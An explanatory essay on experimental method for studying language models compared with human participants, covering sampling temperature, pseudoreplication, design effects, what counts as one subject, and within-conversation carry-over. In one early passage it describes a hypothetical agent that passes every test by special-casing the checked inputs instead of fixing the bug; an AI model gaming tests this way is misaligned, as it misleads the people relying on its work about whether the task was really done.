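# How studying AI behaviour differs from studying human behaviour

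## How an experiment on people and an experiment on a language model are set up

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Because these models take instructions and reply in ordinary language, a researcher can give them a personality questionnaire, a moral dilemma or a bargaining game from experimental economics with almost no change to the wording. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists now do this routinely, some to learn how the models behave and others to find a cheap substitute for human participants. Both groups use methods developed for studying people, which depend on facts too obvious to need stating: a participant is one individual, she remembers what happened a minute ago, and she has probably never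 read the study she is taking part in.

### Where the research comes from

The idea of studying machines as one studies animals is older than today's chatbots. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for a science of how artificial systems such as news rankings, pricing and trading programs, and driverless cars act. They complained that the engineers who built these systems were also nearly the only people studying them, and that engineers seldom have training in experimental method and mostly measure whether a system does its job. Inspecting the code would not be enough, because companies keep much of it secret and even someone who has it often cannot work out what the system will do. Rahwan and colleagues took their plan from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual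 develops it, what function it serves and how it evolved. They argued that all four also apply to machines, including the one about evolution, because past human decisions still shape present designs.

Language models are much easier to study than animals in one respect, because an experimenter can ask them questions. *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade--Montixi, December 2023) compares models with both animals and people as experimental subjects. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe, as part of the series *Large Language Model Psychology*, whose introduction disclaims any attempt at rigorous foundations. The essay's most useful lesson comes from primatology. Other primates excel at recognising the faces of their own species, but scientists long believed that humans were uniquely good at recognising faces because they had tested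 other primates mostly on human ones. For a language model, the nearest thing to a natural habitat is continuing a text, so an experimenter who asks it a direct question about its opinions should consider what kind of text the question resembles and what answer usually follows in such a text.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest early account of the field in *Machine Psychology*. They define machine psychology as the study of the relation between a model's inputs and outputs, using experiments inspired by psychology and related fields. It differs from benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of problems to compare and improve them, and from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the numbers inside the model. Following laboratory practice, they say researchers should predict one behaviour if the model has a certain capacity and another if it lacks it,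 and include a control to rule out other explanations for the first behaviour. A failure does not prove that the capacity is missing, since people who can do arithmetic still sometimes get easy sums wrong.

The newest of these manifestos concerns agents, meaning models that act over many steps, for instance by searching a web shop or editing code. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that a performance score can hide the thing one most wants to know. Take two agents that each fix a bug so that the code passes every test. One has repaired the underlying fault; the other has written special answers for the very cases that the tests check. Formally, if $M$ is the score and $\phi$ the property of interest (here, whether the repair is sound), the agents $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$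 satisfy

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B).$$

A behavioural test is then another measurement of the agents' actions that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. Cherep and colleagues accept the use of scores that capture what matters, but they argue that scores often do not, and that I.Q.-style rankings of agents will not show when this happens.

### The price study with 200 people

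Suppose a company sells a bag of coffee for $5 and wants to know whether shoppers would be less willing to buy it at $8.

In an experiment on people, the researcher first pays a survey firm to recruit 200 adults, ideally a sample that resembles the population of shoppers. Each person reads what the study involves and consents to take part. A computer then randomly assigns 100 of them to the $5 price and the other 100 to the $8 price. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because rich and poor people, and coffee lovers and tea drinkers, end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions. The same is true of traits that the researcher never thought to measure.

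Everyone reads the same instructions apart from the price: imagine that you are in a grocery store and see this bag of coffee at this price; would you buy it? Nobody learns that another price exists. Researchers call this blinding, and they use it so that participants do not guess the hypothesis and answer to please. Suppose that 62 of the 100 people in the $5 group say yes and 41 of the 100 in the $8 group. The estimated effect is a fall of 21 percentage points. Its standard error is

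$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{100}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 35 points. The calculation assumes that the 200 answers came from 200 people who decided separately.

Gui and Toubia (2023) compared people with a language model in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They recruited 1,000 people through the survey platform Prolific, paying extra for a sample representative of the United States. They publicly registered their plan in advance and, following it, dropped 9 respondents who failed attention checks. Each remaining person judged 40 grocery products in random order, each at a randomly drawn price between zero and twice its normal level.

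### How a model produces an answer

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they break an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that determine how it responds. This stage directly trains only prediction, but the model also gains other abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples, which Hagendorff and colleagues note nobody explicitly programmed.

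The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Human raters judge the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answers they prefer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, lists a tendency to agree among the effects of this training. This tendency can distort the results of a study that measures whether the model answers "yes". After training, the developer releases the model as a particular version with fixed weights.

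The researcher sends a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The prompt often begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an ordinary user may never see. The prompt and reply must both fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at any step.

From there the process is a loop, which Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, set out formally. The model computes a score $z(v)$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token according to them, adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. The loop ends when the model produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. With the temperature setting $T$ included, the probability of drawing token $v$ is

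$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z(v)/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z(v')/T)}.$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Lower values favour the most probable token more strongly, and at zero the software always picks it. Higher values make the probabilities more even.

This matters more for the coffee study than one might expect. Say that the model must answer in one word, and that at temperature 1 it gives "yes" a probability of 90% when the bag costs $5 and 70% when it costs $8, with "no" taking the rest. The formula then yields these chances of a "yes":

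| Temperature | At $5 | At $8 | Apparent effect of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 84.5% | 14.3 points |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60.4% | 14.6 points |

A researcher who set the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers would collect 200 identical replies and conclude that the price made no difference. Sun and Zhang found the same kind of distortion in GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They had it choose one of two brands of nappies or neither. At a price where it leaned towards one brand, temperatures below 1 exaggerated that brand's share, while higher temperatures brought the shares closer together.

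Researchers cannot always change the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that the newer gpt-5-nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. That default is the right choice for estimating how often a model gives each answer.

A model's output probabilities are also data, and no human participant can supply them. In an example from Sun and Zhang, a model at temperature zero switches brands if a price cut raises the probability of choosing a brand from 49% to 51%, but not if the cut raises it from 1% to 49%. Anyone who records only the choices will overrate the first change and miss the second, much larger one. Sun and Zhang therefore recorded the probabilities at the token that determines the choice, with 1,000 runs at each of 16 prices. Averaged over the prices, the variance between runs was 0.1109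 for the choices and 0.0046 for the probabilities, so recording choices would take about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision. The method depends on the provider releasing the probabilities, and a table in the same forum discussion lists them as unavailable for one GPT-5 chat model.

Most of GPT-4o's replies in the nappy study opened with a few words such as "I would choose". The software drew each of those words by chance too, so the probabilities at the deciding token depended on the opening. Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may almost determine the final "yes" or "no", in which case chance affects the answer mainly through the words drawn during the reasoning.

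### The price study with 200 runs

To run the coffee study on a language model, the researcher first chooses a model version, which should stay the same throughout. Gui and Toubia, for instance, used the July 2024 release of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The researcher then writes a system prompt telling the model to answer as a customer, in one word, and adds the question as the human participants read it. A short program sends this text 100 times with the price at $5 and 100 times with the price at $8, all at temperature 1. Each run is a new conversation, so the context window contains nothing from the other 199 runs.

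The experiment on a language model needs no recruitment or consent. It also doesn't need random assignment to spread rich and poor participants across the groups, because every run starts from the same weights and only the price differs. However, everything about the shopper and the shop comes from the prompt or the model, and Gui and Toubia found that a model may infer more from the price than the researcher intended.

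If the probabilities are those in the table, about 90 of the first hundred runs and 70 of the second will end in "yes". The researcher can calculate a plausible-looking standard error from these counts, even though they come from 200 runs of a language model and not from 200 people.

Even careful studies do not make the human and model versions of an experiment match at every step. In Gui and Toubia's experiment, each person answered 40 questions in a row, while the model received each question in a separate conversation, with 50 runs for each combination of product and price. Gui and Toubia acknowledge the difference and say they followed standard practice.

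### Four uses of a model

The value of the 200 runs as evidence depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) divided the research into finding out what models can do, using them as models of the mind, and using them in place of survey respondents. Lin's later scheme has four uses and is valuable because it ranks them by the evidence they need.

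Using a model as a research tool is the least demanding case. Suppose the 200 human participants also explained their decisions in a sentence or two, and the researcher has a model sort the explanations into "too expensive", "dislikes coffee" and so on. The study is still about the people, so the researcher only needs to show that the model's sorting agrees with that of competent human coders, that it changes little when the prompt is changed slightly, and that any confidence the model states matches its actual error rate.

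Researchers can also evaluate the model itself, and the evidence must then be about that model. A company that plans to let a model shop for its customers, for instance, has good reason to ask how the model responds to prices. In a related study, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options on a user's behalf and calculated from the choices how much extra the models were in effect willing to pay for each feature. The amounts were generally higher than human benchmarks from the economics literature, and particular ways of prompting shifted them. A count is enough to show that a version of a model answered yes in 70 of 100 runs, but "this model is sensitive to price" is a claim about a psychological property. For such a claim, Lin asks for proof that the answers measure the property, which means showing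 that they are consistent across equivalent questions, relate to other behaviour as the property should, and are not a product of the testing conditions.

When researchers use the model to simulate people, all this still applies, and they must also compare the model with humans. The model must reproduce the spread of human answers or the human effect, a fall of 21 points in the coffee example, and must still do so when the researcher changes the wording, the task or the population. Arguably, the ladder is not quite this strict. A shop that only wants forecasts might reasonably trust a model that had predicted human purchases for hundreds of products, regardless of what its answers measure. Lin's demand is more persuasive for forecasts about a new kind of product or customer, because past matches are a weaker guide there unless someone understands what produced them.

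The most ambitious use treats the language model as a model of human cognition, so that its workings explain how people decide. Matching answers cannot establish this, however many there are. A calculator and a schoolchild can both work out that twelve times twelve is 144, but the calculator's workings don't show how the child got the answer. A language model could likewise reproduce the human response to an $8 bag of coffee from patterns in what people have written about prices, while the shoppers were comparing the price with what they paid last week. Lin therefore requires evidence that the computations inside the language model are informative about those in the human mind.

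## What counts as one subject

The participants in the coffee experiment were easy to count. There were 200 adults, each with one body and one past, and what one of them paid for coffee last week had no effect on the next one's answer. It is harder to say how many subjects there were in the 200 runs of a language model, because the runs all use the same weights and each lasts for one question. The researcher tested one subject if the model is the subject, or 200 if each run is. If the system prompt had named a different shopper each time, one could also argue that the subjects were 200 fictional shoppers.

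### Weights, copies, conversations and characters

The obvious candidate for one subject is a model version, with its fixed weights. On this view, the coffee study asked a single subject the same question 200 times. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) likewise counts each model as one unit in studies that compare models, however many answers it gives.

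Even this count can be wrong, because product names and sets of weights do not always match one to one. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a test of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, each offering two defensible options. Two of the models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, chose each option in exactly the same proportions on all 214 scenarios with usable answers, so Didenko and colleagues concluded that they had in effect tested 19 models. One name may also cover several versions of a model. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. They warn that it may send requests for one model name to different installations over time, some of which may store the weights less precisely.

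A provider loads the same weights onto many machines, so one could instead count each running copy as a subject, but none of the experiments below does. Although identical twins are two subjects despite their shared genes, they go on to lead different lives, whereas answering a question doesn't change a copy's weights. A copy also handles many customers' conversations at once, and the next turn of a conversation may go to another machine. If two copies did answer differently, a researcher would suspect a fault in the set-up before suspecting an individual difference.

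A conversation is closer to what a psychologist means by a subject because it has a past, and what the model wrote earlier influences what it writes next. Some chat products also carry notes from one conversation to another, so the boundary between subjects isn't always clear. Lin treats the session as the unit when a study repeats a questionnaire to find out how consistent one model is. Counted this way, the coffee study has 200 subjects, all with the same training and each asked one question. Comşa and Shanahan, whom Lin cites, have questioned whether current models can meaningfully be said to have persistent memory, genuine beliefs or a continuous identity, but a conversation can be a good statistical unit even if their doubts are justified.

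The last candidate is the character whose answers the model writes. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used such characters as participants in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. Their prompts read like the record of an experiment, which the model completes with the character's answer. In one, Ms. Olson has to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Each new name counted as a new participant, so combining 500 surnames with two titles gave them 1,000. They then paired these characters for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

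In the largest model used for this game, pairs in which the responder was unusually likely to accept one offer between $1 and $4 were also more likely to agree on the others, with correlations above 0.9. If the names made no difference, these correlations would not appear, so the characters did behave consistently. But everything that distinguishes Ms. Huang from Mr. Wagner comes from what the model associates with their names and titles. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies of gender in this game have had conflicting results. An experiment on such characters tests the model's picture of people. Aher and colleagues accept this, and suggest that their method supports seeing these systems as able to simulate many humans rather than as a single intelligence.

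A researcher has to decide which of these her study sampled, because that determines how far its results generalize. She can do that without settling which one is the real subject.

### Counting answers that are not independent

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting dependent observations as if they came from independent subjects. It would be obvious if a researcher asked one shopper a hundred times whether she would buy an $8 coffee and reported a sample of 100. The mistake is easier to make with a language model, because the hundred answers arrive in a spreadsheet with one row each, just as they would from a hundred people. In his review, Lin gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model, analyses them as 1,000 participants, and gets confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

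Lin avoids the mistake by separating three things that are usually the same in a simple survey of people. The unit of observation is a single response to a single item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently sampled or manipulated. In a comparison of models this is the model, but in a study of how wording affects one model it is the prompt. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If a researcher runs each of several models 20 times and averages each model's answers, she has 20 observations per model but only one number per model to analyse, because the model is the unit of analysis.

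The cost of ignoring this can be calculated. Say that a researcher writes 20 prompts, each about a different grocery product, and runs each one 50 times, which yields 1,000 answers. Two answers about the same product will tend to agree, because the model may say yes to milk in nearly every run and to truffle oil in hardly any. The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, measures this tendency. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts: 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if all 50 runs of each prompt agree. With $k$ prompts, $m$ runs of each and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for a single answer, the variance of the overall average is

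$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction is the textbook result for $km$ independent answers. The bracket is there because each answer also varies together with the $m-1$ others from the same prompt. It is known as the design effect, and Didenko and colleagues credit it to the survey statistician Kish. With 50 runs per prompt and $\rho = 0.3$, it comes to

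$$1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7.$$

The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 64 independent ones (1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64). A standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{15.7}$, or about four.

Running each prompt more times hardly helps. However large $m$ becomes, the effective number of answers cannot exceed $k/\rho$, which is 67 here. Ten times as many runs would produce 10,000 answers, but the effective number would be only about 66. If the researcher instead divided the original 1,000 runs among 100 prompts, with 10 runs each, the design effect would fall to 3.7 and the effective number would be 270.

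In real data $\rho$ can be far higher than 0.3. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times on most models and 50 times on three of them, all at temperature zero. The median correlation among answers to the same scenario was 0.985. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these carried only as much information as 214 to 296 independent answers. The repeats added almost no information, so the researchers sensibly analysed one proportion per scenario. Much of this correlation is due to the temperature, because at zero the runs of a prompt can differ only through small irregularities in the computation. Raising the temperature will usually lower $\rho$, so the apparent size of a researcher's sample depends partly on a setting she chose.

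Even the 64 answers describe only one model. To say something about language models in general, she has to sample different models, and there are not many to sample. Lin suggests a minimum of about 20 models for statistical methods that estimate how much models differ, and says that results from fewer than five should be treated as descriptions of the models tested. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time. The problem is arguably worse than these figures indicate, because models from the same developer often share training data and methods and so are hardly independent.

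### How the answers vary

The design effect adjusts the number of answers but doesn't account for why they differ. Shoppers disagree about an $8 bag of coffee because they have different incomes, habits and memories, while runs of the same prompt give different answers because the software draws tokens at random. This randomness may not spread the answers as widely as differences between people do, or in the same pattern.

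The clearest demonstration uses the wisdom of crowds. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses covered a range of 74 pounds, yet the median was only 9 pounds out, an error of less than 1%. Crowds can do this because individual errors partly cancel, and the formula above shows when that works. Write $n$ for the number of guessers, and suppose that each guess has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and that any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of the average is then

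$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr],$$

which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as the crowd grows. With unrelated errors, the average of 787 guesses has a typical error 28 times smaller than that of one guess. With $\rho = 0.3$, no crowd of any size gets below 55% of one person's typical error.

Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to their simulated participants. Five came from an earlier experiment with 52 people, and the researchers wrote the other five in case the models had seen the published ones. Answers from the smaller and older models varied somewhat. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including obscure ones such as the melting point of aluminium (660 degrees centigrade), which a random sample of the public would not all know. On each of the five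 published questions, the middle half of the answers were identical, as they were with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from the later training that makes models more truthful, since the earlier models did not show it. Lin describes the failure as a lack of independent errors, though these results contained hardly any errors. Either way, running the model many times adds little, because the simulated participants will tend to give the same answer, whether the model has learned a right one or a wrong one.

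The spread also shrinks on survey questions, which have no right answer for the runs to converge on. Lin reports a 2024 study in which Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those of human survey respondents. The model reproduced average political attitudes, but its answers varied less than people's and didn't capture how strongly people held their views. The statistical relations between variables also differed from the human ones, and some were reversed.

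A researcher who uses such data to plan a human study will recruit far too few people. Take a treatment that moves the average by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If human answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the usual formula calls for about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula asks for about 44. (The standard deviations are invented for the example, but Lin reports that Bisbee and colleagues met the same problem with real ones.)

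The 11–20 money request game lets researchers compare whole distributions. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 is safe. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request therefore indicates how many steps of "he thinks that I think" a player went through. People typically ask for 17, which is three steps.

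For *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao, Burtch and colleagues had eight models play this game between February and April 2024. They ran each model in 1,000 separate sessions and compared the results with those of the 108 people in the original experiment. GPT-4 and most of the other advanced models of the time asked mainly for 19 or 20. All eight distributions differed from the human one by more than chance could explain. The temperature was 0.5, but a temperature of 1 gave roughly the same results, so the setting does not explain why the answers clustered.

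GPT-3.5 is the exception. Its answers covered every number from 11 to 20 and varied more than the human players' answers, so models don't always vary less than people do. The amount of variation depends on the model and the task, and a wide spread doesn't show that a model contains anything like a population.

Results under changed rules support the same conclusion. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 easier to justify. People chose 19 more often in this variant. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as before, while GPT-3.5 moved towards 12, which implies eight steps of reasoning. In another variant, asking for any amount below 20 cost the same. The distribution of human answers didn't change significantly, but the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly.

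Gao and colleagues also tried to fix the mismatch. Asking the models to reason step by step had very little effect on the largest ones. Examples of human play brought the answers slightly closer to the human pattern, but only GPT-4o, after further training on human results, reproduced it. Gao and colleagues think it had merely learned to imitate the data they supplied. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on a large amount of data from human experiments, also failed to reproduce the pattern.

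These models are now old, and the results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would play. But runs still vary in the same way, and Marks and Vollberg show what that variation looks like in newer models.

### Thirty "LLM-participants"

Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between 20 pence and £12, and to choose between gambles and sure amounts. They collected the main data in June 2026 from nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model and condition, they simulated 30 "LLM-participants", each an independent series of requests with its own seed, a number from 0 to 29 that determines which questions the model gets and in what order. The seed does not control the model's own random sampling.

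In the basic condition, the experimenters sent each question in a separate prompt. A participant gave 80 ratings and made 90 choices, so each participant was 170 separate conversations, none of which contained anything from the others. All 30 participants rated the same 40 outcomes twice. You could shuffle the ratings of a £5 win among them and expect the same results, because only the experimenters' label connects one participant's ratings. This wouldn't work with 30 people, because a person's cheerfulness, for example, affects all her ratings.

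Marks and Vollberg also tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in two other conditions. In the memory condition, each new prompt included the participant's earlier answers. In this condition, participants differed from one another. Some participants' ratings rose in a straight line with the amount of money, and others jumped almost at once to the end of the scale. A plausible explanation is that the first few ratings differed by chance and the later ones stayed consistent with them. In the joint condition, the model rated all 40 outcomes in a single reply, and the participants' ratings followed a few nearly identical straight lines. The same weights thus produced differing individuals or near-copies depending on how the experimenters arranged the questions.

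To calculate confidence intervals, Marks and Vollberg repeatedly drew whole participants at random, with replacement, and refitted their equations each time. This suits the definition because it keeps together the answers that share a history, which is essential in the memory condition and harmless in the basic one. They also state that the intervals cover chance variation in the questions, their order and the model's output, for one model accessed on those dates with those settings. The intervals do not cover variation among people, models or model versions.

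Marks and Vollberg's main result is that eight of the nine models in the basic condition rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in the same kind of task rate the two about equally. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted rating of a £1 gain was 24.3 points stronger than that of a £1 loss, with an interval from 23.6 to 24.9. For Llama 3.1 70B it was 1.3 points weaker, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9. Each interval is little more than a point wide, but the two models are almost 26 points apart. The evidence on whether language models in general favour gains is therefore the count of eight out of nine, and the narrow intervals add little to it. Marks and Vollberg also report that gains had the larger scale in 210 of 270 participants. This describes their data fairly, but the 270 come from only nine models, so treating them as independent subjects in a significance test would be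 pseudoreplication.

I object only to calling the runs "participants". "Thirty participants per condition" sounds like a small psychology experiment, and a reader who skips the methods will assume it was one. "Thirty runs of the question set" would have been clearer.

### When repeated runs are enough

Repeated runs are still the right thing to sample if the claim is about how often one model gives each answer. Lin accepts that fresh runs with the same prompt and settings may be conditionally independent draws from the model's distribution of answers. That is, once the weights, prompt and settings are fixed, the result of one run does not change the chances in the next. Similarly, tossing one coin a thousand times can show whether that coin is biased, but not whether other coins are.

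The standard error in the coffee study is therefore correct for a modest claim about how the model answers those two prompts. With 90 and 70 "yes" answers, the difference of 20 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points. This estimates how far the observed difference may lie from the actual difference in the model's probability of answering "yes" to the two prompts. For a one-word answer, reading the model's probabilities directly would remove even this error.

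The 1,000 runs in the Gao and colleagues study measure each model's distribution very precisely, so they are not a flaw. The comparison with people is limited mainly by the sample of 108 humans. The broader advice to be cautious about using models in place of people is based on eight models from three developers and one game with its variants.

The number of runs can follow from the precision needed. Lin suggests, for example, continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the average is within 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. But a precise answer to a narrow question can easily pass for an answer to a broader one. Take the 20 grocery prompts again, with 50 runs each and $\rho = 0.3$, and suppose that half of the 1,000 answers are "yes". The same spreadsheet then supports these claims to very different degrees:

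| Claim about | What the study must sample | What it has | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| this model version on these 20 prompts | runs | 1,000 runs | 1.3 points |
| this model version on grocery questions of this kind | prompts | 20 prompts, worth about 64 independent answers | 6.3 points |
| language models in general | models | one model | cannot be estimated |
| human shoppers | people | nobody | cannot be estimated |

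The first standard error is smaller than the 1.6 points that the standard formula gives for 1,000 independent answers, because the prompts are fixed and only the variation between runs of the same prompt remains. The second assumes that the 20 prompts are a fair sample of such questions, which may not be true if the researcher made them up.

Extra runs cost little, so researchers can easily add them where more precision is least needed. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which a coefficient of how well scores generalise rose only from 0.347 to 0.365 when the number of repeats went from 1 to 20. In another study they cite, GPT-4 judged the quality of answers, and the researchers compared two methods that cost the same. Six repeats with the options in a fixed order agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time. Three repeats combined with changes in the order of the options agreed slightly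 more often, at 62.5%.

A single subject is also less of a limitation here than in psychology. A national survey needs many shoppers because each one buys coffee only for herself. One version of a language model may advise millions of customers, and a retailer about to install it needs to know only about that version. The retailer's customers will still ask about coffee in thousands of different ways, so a study needs to sample many wordings rather than run a single one 1,000 times.

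## What a subject carries over from earlier questions and sessions

Each of the 200 shoppers in the coffee experiment answered only one question. Most experiments ask each participant several, because recruiting a new person costs far more than asking another question. The earlier questions then affect the answers to later ones. A shopper remembers the last price she saw, gets quicker with practice and careless when she tires, and eventually starts guessing what the researcher hopes to find.

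The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants get the tasks in one order and half in the reverse order. Suppose every shopper had judged the coffee at both prices. Let $a$ be the share who say yes to $5 when that price comes first and $b$ the share who say yes to $8 when that comes first. Let $c_b$ be the change in the answer to $8 when it follows $5, and $c_a$ the change in the answer to $5 when it follows $8. One group then shows a difference of $(b + c_b) - a$ and the other $b - (a + c_a)$, and the average of the two is

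$$(b - a) + \frac{c_b - c_a}{2}.$$

Tiredness changes both second answers by about the same amount, so it cancels, but the effect of the contrast between the prices doesn't. Eight dollars looks expensive after five, so $c_b$ might be −6 points, and five looks cheap after eight, so $c_a$ might be +6. The study would then measure a true fall of 21 points as 27. To prevent this kind of carry-over, the researcher needs to leave a gap long enough for people to forget the first price, or use a separate group for each price.

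### Three answers in one conversation

None of this is necessary with a language model if each question gets a fresh conversation. No run changes the weights or adds anything to the next run's context window, so fatigue and practice affect the ten-thousandth run no more than the first. Using separate groups doubles the cost of a study on people but adds only a few pence to a study on a model.

Inside one conversation the position is reversed. At every turn the model receives the whole transcript so far, including its own replies, and predicts the next token from all of it. A person half remembers what she said ten minutes ago, whereas the model gets its earlier answers back word for word, at least until the transcript outgrows the context window. The probability of three answers $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ in one conversation is therefore

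$$P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1)\,P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2),$$

while in three fresh conversations it is simply $P(a_1)\,P(a_2)\,P(a_3)$.

A researcher who wants to know whether a model is cautious might ask it to choose between £50 for certain and a coin toss for £120, between a steady job and a start-up, and between a familiar restaurant and a new one. When she asks each question in a fresh conversation, the model picks the safe option 60% of the time. She then asks all three in one conversation. The first answer is still safe 60% of the time, but the transcript then contains a cautious or a bold reply, and text usually continues in the style in which it started. If the second answer matches the first 95% of the time, and the third matches those two 98% of the time, then 93% of conversations will contain three matching answers (0.95 × 0.98), compared with 28% of sets of three answers from fresh conversations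 (0.6³ + 0.4³).

A hundred such conversations look like a personality study that found about 56 consistently cautious participants, 37 consistently bold ones and a few who waver. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of how closely answers to a questionnaire's items correlate, is about 0.97 if the third answer is a coin toss whenever the first two disagree. Few questionnaires for people reach that value. If each answer came from a fresh conversation and the answers were then grouped in threes, alpha would be about zero.

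But the bold participants' boldness doesn't carry over to new conversations. If the researcher puts three new questions of the same kind to the model in fresh conversations, it will again choose the safe option 60% of the time, whichever participant she thinks she is talking to. People also try to be consistent with their earlier answers, so a human questionnaire creates some of its own consistency. A cautious person will still be cautious next month, though, which is why psychologists test people twice. With a model, the researcher can also check more directly by writing a bold first answer into the transcript herself. If bold answers follow, the transcript was enough to produce them. If anything here is a trait, it is the model version's tendency to choose the safe option 60% of the time, rather than the boldness or caution seen in any of the hundred conversations.

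### Getting lost

Earlier turns can also make a model worse at a task it can do. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, arithmetic and three other tasks, and split each into fragments. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, some melt, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user, played by another model, first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for his snowball fight. The user then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one fact at a time. For comparison, the model under test also got the original instruction whole and, separately, the fragments as a list in a single message. Fifteen models were tested on each version ten times, for a total of more than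 200,000 conversations.

Models given the list achieved 95.1% of their score on the original instruction, so the rewording had done little harm. When the same fragments arrived over several turns, scores fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. The models mainly became less reliable. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th percentile of the ten scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model that had received the same facts by the end might solve the problem in one conversation and fail badly in the next. The researchers found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong attempts.

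In another of their conditions, the simulated user repeated all the facts in one message at the end of a split conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same facts as a list in a new conversation. The earlier messages in the transcript therefore lowered the score by about 14 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve the problem either. For GPT-4o, it cut the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole instruction came at once, but a gap of around 30 remained in split conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. There, a slightly different first reply changes the input to every later reply.

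Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what the model takes them to mean, rather than to a basic lack of ability. The paper proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's vague messages as explicit instructions, which reduced the loss significantly. Whichever explanation is right, an experimenter who spreads her instructions over six messages is giving a different test from one who puts them all in a single message.

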